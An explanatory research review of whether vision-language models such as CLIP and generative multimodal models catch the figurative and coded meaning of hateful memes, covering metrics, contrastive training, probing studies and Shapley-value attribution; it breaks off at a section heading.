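# Do vision-language models miss the figurative and coded meaning of hateful memes?

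## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An internet meme is usually a picture with a short line of text over it, which people copy, alter and pass on. Most are jokes. A hateful meme attacks people for their race, religion, sex, disability or something similar, and it can do so without containing a hateful word or a hateful picture. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a deliberately mild example, a photograph of a skunk with the line "love the way you smell today". Neither the picture nor the line is insulting alone, but together they insult whoever receives them. The same line over a picture of roses would be a compliment, and the same photograph with a remark about how skunks smell would be a plain statement about skunks.

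People post far more memes than moderators can look at, so researchers train vision-language models (any model that takes images and text together) to tell hateful memes from harmless ones. Some of those researchers suspect that the models recognize what a meme shows, such as a skunk, but miss its figurative or coded meaning.

A person gets the skunk joke at once, but getting it takes several steps. They recognize the animal, read the line, and notice that the two don't fit, because nobody loves the smell of a skunk. They resolve this by inferring that "you" smell like the animal, a comparison that appears nowhere in the meme. Then they work out who "you" is. *M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) orders the ingredients of a meme in much the same way, from text and visible objects, through the scene and background knowledge, up to what it calls analogical mapping, a pattern of the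 form "X is Y" that usually ties something in the picture to something in the text.

The last step is finding the target, which determines whether the meme is rude or hateful. Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, including comparing them to animals. So the skunk meme is only mean when sent to a friend, but it is hate speech when aimed at a religious group. The definition excludes attacks on terrorist organisations and mockery of famous people for something unrelated to a protected characteristic. A model could understand the comparison and still get the label wrong if it misidentifies the target.

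In *Text or Image?* (February 2024), Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues concluded that current multimodal classifiers mainly align image and text at a concrete level, matching objects to words. They wrote that image and text in hateful content are usually related at a more abstract, metaphorical level, which current models and training methods fail to capture.

The evidence for this claim about mechanism is indirect. The team inferred the claim from how adding machine-written captions affected scores and a measure of each input's influence, and did not measure the level of alignment itself. The wording is also a little loose, since the key sentence refers to metaphorical alignment in "hate text classifiers", while the surrounding argument seems to be about the memes.

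The models were also old at the time. The team tested VisualBERT and UNITER, which date from 2019 and 2020, and a combination of a text model (RoBERTa) with an image model (ResNet). They named MiniGPT-4, an early chatbot that reads images, as a candidate but left such models out, citing their tendency to invent content. The published claim therefore covers one family of models, which does not include most of the systems people use now.

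### Three families of model

A *fusion classifier* turns the image and the text into numerical features, combines them, and outputs a label. It cannot explain its label or do any other task. In early fusion, one network mixes the two inputs and learns a joint representation, as in VisualBERT and UNITER. In late fusion, separate models summarize the image and the text, and a last step joins the summaries. Papers differ on where the boundary lies. Aggarwal and colleagues call their RoBERTa and ResNet combination late fusion because it joins finished features, whereas Kiela and colleagues use the term only for averaging two models' output scores and treat joined features as a middle case.

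Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, argued that neither arrangement suits memes. Early fusion was designed for tasks such as captioning, where the text describes the picture, but a meme's text generally doesn't. They pointed out that the insult in the skunk meme comes from combining the skunk in the image with "you" in the text, in the context of "smell".

A *dual encoder* has one network for images and another for text. Each produces a vector, a list of numbers, and the model scores how close the two vectors are, normally by the cosine of the angle between them. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021. In training, CLIP takes a batch of N image-text pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every text in an N × N grid, and adjusts its weights to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower the rest (*Generative Models*, 2026). OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement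 describes the task as picking the right text for an image out of 32,768 candidates. Its developers expected that the model would have to recognise visual concepts and "associate them with their names" to do this, which is close to a description of literal matching.

To label a meme "hateful" or "harmless" with a dual encoder, researchers must either compare the image with written descriptions of each label or add a small classifier that takes the image and text vectors as input. Kumar and Nandakumar added a classifier, so their system is a fusion classifier built on a dual encoder.

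A *generative multimodal model* is a large language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how it can be used as a classifier in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*. The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every word it could produce next, and the user checks whether the model outputs "benign" or "hateful". The same model can also write a justification, which makes its mistakes easier to study. However, its answer can change with the wording of the question.

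### Literal, figurative and coded meaning

The skunk photograph with a remark about how skunks smell has a literal meaning, which a reader can understand just by linking the word "skunk" to the animal pictured. *Literal matching* means linking a word to the object it names. The 2024 claim's term for this is alignment at a concrete level.

Figurative meaning differs from what the meme literally shows or says. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a grumpy-looking cat with the words "I came, I saw, I complained". A reader who knows Caesar's boast, "I came, I saw, I conquered", will see that the changed last word makes the joke. The paper covers six types of figurative meaning: allusion, exaggeration, irony, anthropomorphism (human traits given to animals or things, or the reverse), metaphor and contrast. The skunk meme is a metaphor that is also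 ironic.

Coded meaning depends on a convention shared within a group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) studied political phrases that carry one message for the general public and another for an in-group. A mild example is "family values", which most people hear as praise of home life, while some religious conservatives also hear a signal about positions the speaker leaves unstated. The wording alone doesn't reveal the second message, and insiders change their codes once outsiders catch on. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist in-group vocabulary, relied on experts to judge, with the help of usage examples, whether each term belonged to a group's private language.

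The line between figurative and coded meaning is less clear than the definitions suggest. Someone who has never heard of Caesar will miss the cat joke, just as an outsider misses a code word. The useful difference is what a reader needs to recover the meaning. A stranger can work out a metaphor with general knowledge and some thought, but has to be told what a code means. A model that fails on metaphors may therefore need a quite different fix from one that fails on codes.

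### Four explanations for a missed meme

When a model labels a hateful meme harmless, one possible cause is literal matching, in which the model names the objects and reads the words but never makes the comparison. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed the written justifications of four generative models and found cases that look like this. One meme puts a cheerful caption about a family holiday over a picture of a migrant family in distress. Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model from Anthropic, described a family trip and found nothing hateful.

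A model may also misread a meme because it lacks a fact. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemeBench*, show a meme of an ancient Chinese official holding an Oscar statuette. A model described the picture correctly but did not recognise Zhuge Liang, a statesman famous for mourning his rival Zhou Yu, so it interpreted the scene as political scheming instead of a joke about grief as a performance. Wang and colleagues score the visible content, the identity of the people, the background knowledge and the reasoning separately, because a single score for the whole explanation would not show which part the model got wrong.

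These two causes are easy to confuse. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the models missed a cruel joke about a child with cancer, and attribute this to a failure to access real-world knowledge. The models' justifications did not mention illness, but that doesn't show that the models lacked the knowledge, since a language model can easily have knowledge it doesn't use. To tell the two causes apart, one has to ask the model for the fact directly, or supply it and see whether the answer changes.

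A third cause is misreading the picture, including the words printed on it. LLaVA-7B, a small open model, correctly labelled a misogynistic meme as hateful but justified the label with a phrase that was not in the meme, an answer that would still be scored as a success. When given only instructions, the same model recognised Nazi soldiers in a historical photograph and called the meme hateful. With three worked examples in the prompt, it described a black-and-white photo of people from the past and called it harmless. Misreading can therefore depend on the prompt, which makes it hard to infer from one wrong answer what a model can recognise.

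The remaining explanation is that a model may lean towards one answer largely regardless of the meme. Zhou and colleagues found that all eight of their models tended to report figurative meaning in memes that had none, so a correct "yes, this is a metaphor" from those models is weak evidence of understanding. In the study by Chowdhury and colleagues, two models called a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Models can also lean towards "harmless". Testing for either lean requires harmless memes that resemble hateful ones, such as the *benign confounders* of Kiela and colleagues, which were made by changing only the image or only the text of a hateful meme.

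Some errors fit none of the four neatly. The error analysis in *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, describes a model that identified the meme template and read the dialect correctly, but treated a sectarian or misogynistic attack as satire. The model may be drawing the line between a nasty joke and hate in the wrong place. If it sets too high a bar for calling a meme hateful, its scores will look the same as those of a model that leans towards answering "harmless".

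### Scores, and what a constant answer earns

*Precision* is the share of memes the model calls hateful that really are. *Recall* is the share of hateful memes that it catches. *F1* combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Researchers can compute F1 for the hateful class or for the harmless class, and *macro-F1* is the average of the two.

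For example, Chowdhury and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B, an open model, on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes. Its recall on the hateful memes was 0.34 and its precision 0.70, so it caught about 85 of them, missed about 165 and wrongly flagged about 35 harmless ones. F1 was 0.45 for the hateful class and 0.68 for the harmless class, which average to a macro-F1 of about 0.57.

Now take a "model" that answers "hateful" every time. Let p be the share of memes that are hateful. Every hateful meme gets caught, so recall is 1. Precision is p, because that is the share of its "hateful" answers that happen to be right. Then

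F1 (hateful class) = 2p / (1 + p)

The model never answers "harmless", so its F1 on that class is 0, and the average of the two is

macro-F1 = p / (1 + p)

For p = 2/3, these come to 0.80 and 0.40. The test set in *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) is 66.7% hateful, so a model could reach an F1 of 0.80 on it by calling every meme hateful. The macro-F1 of a model that always answers "harmless" follows from the same formula, with 1 − p in place of p.

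| Share of hateful memes | Always "hateful": F1, hateful class | Always "hateful": macro-F1 | Always "harmless": macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 67% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The middle row applies to the balanced set that Chowdhury and colleagues used. GPT-4o mini had the best F1 on the hateful class, 0.62, so all four models did worse on that measure than a program that always answers "hateful", though they did better on macro-F1. The top row matches HarMeme, a set of memes about Covid-19 and US politics in which 26% are hateful. Several classifiers that Aggarwal and colleagues had trained on other data scored about the row's 0.42 there. On a set that is two-thirds hateful, a coin flip gets a macro-F1 of about 0.49, more than either constant answer.

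*AUROC* avoids much of this. It is the probability that the model scores a random hateful meme higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A constant answer therefore gets exactly 0.5 whatever the mix of memes. Kiela and colleagues recommended AUROC as the main metric for their test, and *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) lists it with accuracy and macro-F1 as the usual choices in the field. But AUROC needs a graded score, and a generative model's one-word reply doesn't provide one unless the researcher can see the probabilities behind it.

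Studies of generative models often report only accuracy and F1, which need to be read together. Mei and colleagues report that GPT-4o has an accuracy of 52.4% and an F1 of 5.6% on Harm-P, a set of harmful political memes. With accuracy above one half, such a low F1 must be for the harmful class, and the two figures imply that memes correctly labelled harmful made up between one and two per cent of the whole test. GPT-4o seems to have called nearly everything harmless, but we can't tell from these figures whether it missed the point of the memes or set a very high bar for harm.

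## What training on captioned images rewards, and what models store

Aggarwal and colleagues blamed both training methods and models for the failure to get past the concrete level. The claim about training is easier to examine, because a dual encoder's training rule is short enough to work through by hand.

### Contrastive training, step by step

Each of CLIP's training examples pairs an image with the text that appeared with it on the web, and training raises the similarity of the true pairs in a batch of N while lowering the rest. The exact rule starts from s(i, j), the cosine similarity of image i and text j. The softmax formula turns these similarities into probabilities:

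p(text j | image i) = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) / τ)

The sum runs over all N texts in the batch. The temperature τ is a small positive number that training usually adjusts along with the weights. Dividing by it turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability.

Ideally all of the probability goes to the text that really belongs to the image, so the loss for image i is −log p(text i | image i). It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Each text also has to pick out its own image, by the same formula with the roles swapped. The contrastive loss averages the two directions over the batch:

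L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [log p(text i | image i) + log p(image i | text i)]

The program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L and goes on to the next batch.

In this invented example, a batch has three pairs: a photo of a skunk with a plain caption, a photo of a cat with its caption, and a perfume advertisement with the line from the skunk meme, "love the way you smell today". The line is sincere under the perfume but would be ironic next to the skunk. The table shows how well each text matches the skunk photo, with τ = 0.01.

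| Text | Similarity to the skunk photo | Similarity / τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a skunk walking across a lawn" | 0.30 | 30 | 0.980 |
| "a black and white cat in a garden" | 0.26 | 26 | 0.018 |
| "love the way you smell today" | 0.24 | 24 | 0.002 |

The similarities differ by a few hundredths, but the plain caption gets nearly all of the probability. With τ = 1, each text would get about a third. The loss for the photo is −ln 0.980, or about 0.02, and training can lower it further by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong text's similarity is that text's probability divided by τ, about 1.8 for the cat caption and 0.24 for the perfume line. So training pushes the ironic perfume line away from the skunk photo, though about seven times less strongly than the cat caption, which means that the connection a reader of the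 skunk meme has to make is treated as a small mistake.

Now suppose that somebody had posted the meme, so the web data pair the skunk photo with the ironic line. The line is then the correct match, and the loss for the photo jumps to about 6.0. Training strongly increases the similarity between the photo and the line without recording why they go together. A dual encoder gives one number for how well an image and a text match, so a caption, a joke and an insult could all get the same number.

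### Where memes break the pattern

Kumar and Nandakumar point out that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs in which image and text usually mean the same thing, which isn't always true of hateful memes. Zhou and Chen (2020) made a similar observation before CLIP in *Multimodal Learning for Hateful Memes Detection*. They called the image and text in memes "weakly aligned or even irrelevant" and gave the example of a cat on a couch under sentences that have nothing to do with it. A plain caption repeats part of what the picture shows, and the contrastive loss rewards a model for finding that overlap. The skunk meme has little overlap because its text mentions no animal.

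However, the formula isn't specific to objects. Training rewards any information that helps to pick the right text out of the batch, and on the web this often includes more than the names of things. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that this explains the abstract concepts they found inside CLIP. They write that captioning photos taken at a stadium requires recognising the sport and may require knowing the players. Pictures of politicians and celebrities are harder still, they add, because the caption may depend on who is talking and what that person usually talks about.

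The same reasoning applies to memes that come with an explanation. If a web page shows the skunk meme and explains that it insults whoever receives it, the image is the whole meme, including the printed line, and the text is the explanation. This pair fits the assumption behind the training because the text describes what the image means. Training on enough such pairs would reward a model for learning what memes mean. We don't know how many CLIP's training data contains, since OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs.

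Generative multimodal models may also get figurative understanding from the language model at their core. People often compare each other to animals in writing, so a model trained on large amounts of text has had many chances to learn what such comparisons mean. If the vision component identifies a skunk and the printed line, the language model could then make the comparison, and literal matching would be a sufficient first step.

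That is an argument about what these models could do, but Claude 3 Haiku took the migrant family for holidaymakers despite having a capable language model. Tests on memes can show whether such mistakes are exceptions. Researchers can also look inside the models, or test how they handle single words, to see what they learned in training.

### Does learning from pictures favour concrete words?

Researchers call such tests *probes*. Some read a property directly off a model's internal vectors, and others train a small classifier to do so. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it when captioning a photo or labeling a meme. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read.

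Much of the probing relevant to literal matching uses *concreteness*, the degree to which people can see, touch or otherwise sense what a word refers to. Researchers usually measure it with a list of about 40,000 English words that people rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). "Banana" scores near the top and "accountability" near the bottom.

A model can learn a word from pictures only if the pictures paired with that word have something in common. Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, collected images for 500 very concrete and 500 very abstract nouns, up to 25 per noun from Bing and up to 500 from Flickr. For each image, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar features, belonged to the same noun. With features from a Vision Transformer, an image-classification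 network, 26.44% of the neighbours matched for concrete nouns in the Bing set, against 2.83% for abstract nouns. Chance would give about 0.1%, so even the abstract nouns had some visual regularity. The gap was smaller on the messier Flickr photos, 6.67% against 3.71% with 25 images per noun.

The Vision Transformer was trained on images with object labels, which may favour concrete nouns, although only 36 of the 1,000 nouns were among those labels. It was also an image-only model, so the result concerns how hard the learning problem is and leaves open how well a vision-language model handles it.

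Tater and colleagues also looked at why images of the same noun differ. People often illustrate words such as "intention" by writing the word into the picture, because they have nothing better to show. The researchers asked people to describe one picture for "equality", a group of colourful hands, in a single word. Of the 39 answers, 27 referred to the colours, so without the word "equality", most people described this symbol literally too.

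If abstract words have less consistent pictures, learning from pictures should help models less with those words. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on up to 2.1 million captioned images. The models learned to predict the next word and also to match each word of a caption to the image, using almost none of the surrounding sentence for the matching. Their judgments of word relatedness were closer to people's than those of models trained only on the captions. They agreed with people more on concrete words than on abstract ones, whereas concreteness made no difference to the text-only models. The images barely improved agreement on pairs of verbs, perhaps because a still image shows little about an action.

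Zhuang and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment by their group that is more relevant to memes. Matching images to single words taught word meanings efficiently, but matching images to whole sentences, as CLIP does, was significantly less efficient than matching single words or learning from text alone. Metaphor and irony usually depend on the whole sentence, so this result is unpromising for a CLIP-like objective. The scale was tiny, though, with at most 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in the later study. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the bias towards concrete words may arise because their method lacks a mechanism for learning abstract ones, or because their data is closer to what a child takes in than to what an adult does.

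*Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) compared the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, without its image network, with BERT, a model trained on text alone. One probe fills the gap in a sentence such as "I see the ..." with a word and measures how far the sentence's vector moves, on the theory that a striking word will affect the rest of the sentence more. The scores correlated with human ratings of how concrete the words are at 0.603 for CLIP and 0.414 for the standard-sized BERT. CLIP also named the usual colour of things correctly 84% of the time, against 35% for BERT.

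CLIP did badly on language tasks that had little to do with vision. It chose the right verb to fill a gap in a sentence from ten options 13% of the time, while BERT managed 90%. It correctly judged whether a sentence from a film review was favourable 56% of the time, barely better than chance. That looks like a problem for memes, because tone matters in an ironic line.

However, part of the gap may come from the probe. Alper and colleagues tested BERT on the verbs by having it predict a missing word, which it was trained to do and CLIP cannot do. Sentence-BERT, also trained only on text, took the same indirect test as CLIP and also did poorly, scoring 24% on the verbs and 55% on the reviews. So the low scores don't prove that CLIP's text network fails to capture tone. The concreteness comparison is more reliable because all the models were tested the same way.

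Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, compared BERT, a text-only model, with a version that other researchers had trained further on captioned photos. They measured how tightly 117 words clustered by group in each model's vectors, using six concrete groups (such as vegetables and vehicles) and three abstract ones (emotions, legal and ethical terms). On a scale where 1 is perfect clustering, training with images raised the score from 0.52 to 0.62 for concrete groups and from 0.34 to 0.42 for abstract ones.

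Concrete words started ahead and stayed ahead, but the abstract groups gained nearly as much. Sauter and colleagues suspect that the remaining bias comes from the caption datasets, which contain mostly concrete concepts. If so, captions with more abstract content might reduce it. They computed their clustering scores from a projection fitted using the group labels, so the scores measure how well the groups can be separated and may overstate how well the model separates them by itself.

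*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) extended the comparison to much larger models. Roy and colleagues paired Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with the Llama 3.2 Vision models that Meta built on top of them. They used only text prompts, to test whether training with images had changed how the models handle language. On seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as school science and common sense, the vision models were more accurate, scoring 77.5% against 68.0% in the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% in the larger. Roy and colleagues also scored each question by the average concreteness of its words and found that the vision models' advantage grew with concreteness.

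A model's *attention* determines how much each word draws on the words around it, and abstract words should need more context than concrete ones. The correlation between a word's concreteness and the spread of its attention was −0.12 in the smaller text model and −0.16 in its vision counterpart. In the larger pair, it was −0.02 in the text model and −0.10 in the vision model. These correlations are in the predicted direction but weak. When the larger models rated words for concreteness, the vision model came closer to human ratings, and its agreement with people improved more sharply as words became more concrete.

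Another measure gives less support to the idea that vision training favors concrete words. Roy and colleagues grouped words by concreteness and measured how scattered each group was. They report that vision training tightened the most concrete group the most. But in their figures, the scatter of that group fell by 0.10 in both pairs of models, while the scatter of the most abstract group fell by 0.12 and 0.11. The measurement is also rough, because they first reduced each word's vector to two dimensions with t-SNE, which distorts distances.

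The large accuracy gains are also hard to attribute to learning from images. The vision models consist of the text models plus an image network and connecting layers, which have nothing to process when the prompt contains no image. When Meta released Llama 3.2, it said it had deliberately left the language model's weights unchanged while training the image parts, to preserve the model's skill with text. A vision model should therefore answer a text-only question much as its text-only counterpart does. The gains of roughly seven to ten points might instead come from differences in the versions the team compared or in how they ran the tests. The same doubt applies to the differences in attention, clustering and ratings. Roy and colleagues also caution that they studied a single family of models and couldn't control for how common each word was in the training data.

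The probes support a modest version of the literal-matching claim. In most of these tests, learning from captioned images helps more with concrete words than with abstract ones, though it seems to help with both. How much this matters depends on the meme. Many hateful comparisons use concrete things, such as an animal and a group of people, which are easy to photograph. A model could have excellent vectors for "skunk" and "smell" and still not combine them with "you". A weakness in abstract words would matter more for memes about ideas such as loyalty or betrayal. None of these experiments tested metaphor directly.

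### What CLIP stores besides objects

The strongest evidence that CLIP is not purely literal comes from its individual neurons, the units that make up each layer of a network. Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer on the image side of four CLIP models. For each neuron, they found the dataset images that excited it most, generated artificial images to excite it, and showed it pictures of English words. In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% responded to one recognisable theme, 18% to several and 6% to nothing they could identify.

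Many of the themes went beyond objects. The best-known neuron responds to photos of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man, people in his costume and an image of the word "spider". Others respond to emotions, and one of these reacts to slang for surprise as well as to surprised faces. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's own summary of the work, describes a finance neuron that reacts to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. A piggy bank is a pottery animal that stands for money by convention, so linking it to finance is already a step from what a picture shows to what it stands for.

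Some of the themes that CLIP stores relate directly to hate. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Hitler's face, Nazi symbols and loosely related things such as German food. Another, which they labelled "toxic", responds to hate speech and sexual content. CLIP also contains prejudiced associations. According to OpenAI, a Middle East neuron is associated with terrorism, and another neuron fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The company likened the second pairing to earlier photo-tagging incidents that it considers unacceptable. Racist memes make the same comparison on purpose. A stored association like this might help a classifier spot such a meme, but it might also make the classifier flag harmless photos of the people the memes attack.

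Goh and colleagues suggest that abstract themes on the image side result naturally from contrastive training. Language models learn abstract topics from text, so to match the two sides, either the text network has to lose those topics or the image network has to develop visual counterparts. They call the second outcome "inverse grounding", because researchers usually hope that images will tie language to the physical world, whereas here the text makes vision more abstract. One would expect nearly the opposite if training on captions taught only the names of objects.

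Association still falls well short of understanding a joke. Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as something like topic detectors, which fire for whatever belongs to a theme. A neuron that links skunks with bad smells would supply one premise of the skunk meme, but it would also fire for a nature documentary about skunks. To understand the meme, the reader has to notice that the line is insincere and that "you" takes the place of the animal.

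Information about hateful symbols appears in CLIP's complete vectors as well as in single neurons. A study of how hateful memes evolve found that relations between images, or between an image and a text, follow consistent patterns in these vectors. The study used the patterns to examine how people make new hateful memes by combining visual elements from several images or by fusing a hateful image with information from text. A model that could only name objects would be of little use for this. The main case was an antisemitic caricature, and the data came from the anonymous message board 4chan.

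The people who ran the study already knew that the caricature was antisemitic, though. To group its variants, a model mainly has to register that the drawings look alike and that a text has altered them in a consistent way. Similarity between variants can't show whether the vectors also capture the coded meaning, which is that the drawing attacks Jews. In *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2023) say that CLIP-based systems also lack sensitivity to the subtle differences between hateful and harmless memes. They address this with further contrastive training on memes.

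### From stored information to use

Probes can also understate what a model stores. CLIP can often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers searched for a "San Francisco" neuron and didn't find one. They think the information is spread over many neurons, as a direction in the model's activations or some more complex pattern. If the same is true of hateful codes, looking for a neuron that responds to each code would miss most of what CLIP stores.

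To learn whether a model uses what it stores, researchers have to change something and observe the output. Goh and colleagues changed the input. When they overlaid the word "iPod" several times on a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI also reports that exciting the finance neuron with dollar signs made the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. CLIP evidently uses these associations in its decisions, but crudely, since the theme of the printed word outweighed the clearly visible animal.

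This matters for memes because they have text printed on them. The vector that CLIP's image network produces for a meme may reflect the words as much as the picture. The skunk joke works only if the reader considers the words and the picture separately and notices that they clash. A vector that merges "smell" and the animal into a common theme could lose that clash, even if it keeps some trace of every part of the joke.

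Changing the activity of a model's neurons can show whether they affect its output, which a probe alone cannot. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) does this with a language model that learned only from text before researchers connected it to vision. Some of the model's neurons respond to particular content in images, and altering their activity can remove the corresponding concept from the caption.

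That experiment tested captioning, which mostly requires naming what is visible. A comparable test of figurative meaning would suppress a model's internal association between skunks and bad smells, then check whether the model interprets the meme as a compliment instead of an insult. Steering vectors, which are learned vectors added to a model's activations without changing its weights, make roughly this kind of intervention possible.

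## Studies that weigh the image against the text

Most researchers who study hateful-meme classifiers remove or replace the image or the text, or calculate how much each contributed to the label, without examining the model's internals. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded from experiments like these that classifiers align image and text at a concrete level.

### Memes from an unfamiliar dataset

They first trained VisualBERT, UNITER and their combination of RoBERTa and ResNet on one dataset at a time. HarMeme has about 3,500 memes, and MAMI has 10,000, half of them misogynistic. Hateful Memes is the mixed set of 10,000 that Kiela and colleagues built. Each classifier then labelled test memes from all three datasets, so two of its three tests were cross-domain.

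The average macro-F1 was 0.76 when the training and test memes came from the same set and 0.47 when they didn't. The table breaks these averages down by test set and includes scores for a text-only classifier and a coin flip, whose score can be calculated from the share of hateful memes.

| Test set | Trained on the same set | Trained on another set | Text-only BERT | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
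| HarMeme | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| MAMI | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a text-only BERT classifier on about 107,000 posts from nine hate speech datasets. It did slightly better than the average meme classifier from another domain. They inferred that only the text of a meme helps a classifier to generalise.

However, the models hardly generalised at all. The text-only model scored 0.01 to 0.03 above chance, and the meme classifiers scored slightly below it. Models that are close to guessing will score alike whatever they rely on. The best cross-domain scores came from models that use the image. After training on Hateful Memes, VisualBERT scored 0.60 on MAMI and UNITER scored 0.57 on HarMeme, against 0.53 and 0.48 for the text-only model. The comparison was also uneven, since the text-only model was trained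 on nine datasets and each meme classifier on one.

Other teams saw similar drops. *Understanding the Generalizability of Hateful Memes Detection Models Against COVID-19-related Hateful Memes* (Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues) took three classifiers that Facebook AI had trained on Hateful Memes and tested them on 5,000 Twitter memes about Covid-19. Their F1 scores on the hateful class were 0.33, 0.21 and 0.05, while answering "hateful" every time would have scored 0.42. *Feels Bad Man* (Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues, 2022) trained UNITER on Hateful Memes and got an AUROC of 0.56 on memes from 4chan. The model caught only 24% of the hateful ones. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) found the same problem in generative models. Fine-tuning them on one meme dataset brought no consistent improvement on others, and adding worked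 examples to the prompt didn't help either.

Missed metaphors could cause such drops, but so could simpler differences, such as how each dataset defines hatefulness. Guo and colleagues included attacks on individuals and organisations, whereas Kiela and colleagues exclude them unless they concern a protected characteristic. A classifier that had learned the narrower definition perfectly would still lose points on the Covid-19 memes. Kirk et al. (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, collected memes from Pinterest and found two further differences. Software has to extract the text from real memes, which introduces errors, and real memes are more varied, including screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background.

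### How Shapley values divide the credit

Cross-domain scores don't reveal which input a classifier used. To find out, Aggarwal and colleagues applied a method that Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) introduced in *MM-SHAP*. It builds on Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the parts of the meme and the winnings are the classifier's output. A player's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join:

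φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of players that doesn't include j, and v(S) is the classifier's output when it is given only that group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group joins before j.

The picture and the text are the two players, so they can be added in only two orders. The scores below are invented. They represent a classifier's ratings of how insulting two memes are, the skunk meme and one whose picture and text are each insulting on their own.

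| What the classifier sees | Skunk meme | Two separate insults |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Picture only | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| Text only | 0.20 | 0.475 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the skunk meme, the picture adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.60 if it comes after the text, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.325. The text adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.65 if it comes after the picture, so its Shapley value is 0.375. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80, and the text's share is 54%.

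In the other meme, the picture adds 0.325 and the text 0.375, whichever is added first. The Shapley values are the same as for the skunk meme, although the classifier had to combine the picture and text there and only added up two separate clues here. To distinguish these cases, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, calculate the combined effect, or interaction, separately. It is the score for both inputs, minus the score for each alone, plus the score for neither. That gives 0.55 for the skunk meme and 0 for the other. Ordinary Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two inputs, so the text's share can't show whether a classifier connected them.

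Even the interaction would not distinguish figurative from literal meaning. Checking whether a caption names the animal in the photo also takes both inputs.

For real memes, every word or piece of a word is a player, and so is every patch of the picture. A meme with 14 words and 16 patches has 30 players and more than a billion possible groups, so the method samples a small number of them. It hides words behind a mask marker and blacks out patches. Finally, it adds up the sizes of the Shapley values, ignoring their signs:

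text share = Σ |φ| over the text / Σ |φ| over text and picture

The method discards the sign of each contribution, so a word that pushes the classifier towards "harmless" counts as much as one that pushes it towards "hateful". It also does not account for whether the label was right. A high text share therefore means that the text influenced the classifier, whether or not it made the classifier more accurate.

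The text share averaged 83% for the RoBERTa and ResNet combination. It fell to 52% when the team retrained the classifier with a machine-written description of the picture added to the meme's text. They took this to mean the classifier had started to link the caption to the matching content in the picture.

Both figures have other possible explanations. The 83% may partly reflect the training data. Kiela and colleagues found that when one input alone made a meme in their set hateful, it was almost always the text, so a classifier has good reason to favour text. The 52% is close to what the method would give a classifier that barely responds to its input. Sampling leaves small random errors in every Shapley value, and these add up because the method ignores the values' signs. The team cut each picture into about as many patches as the text had tokens, so the errors would push the share towards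 one half. A share near 50% can therefore mean balanced use of both inputs or very little use of either.

### Captions and swapped faces

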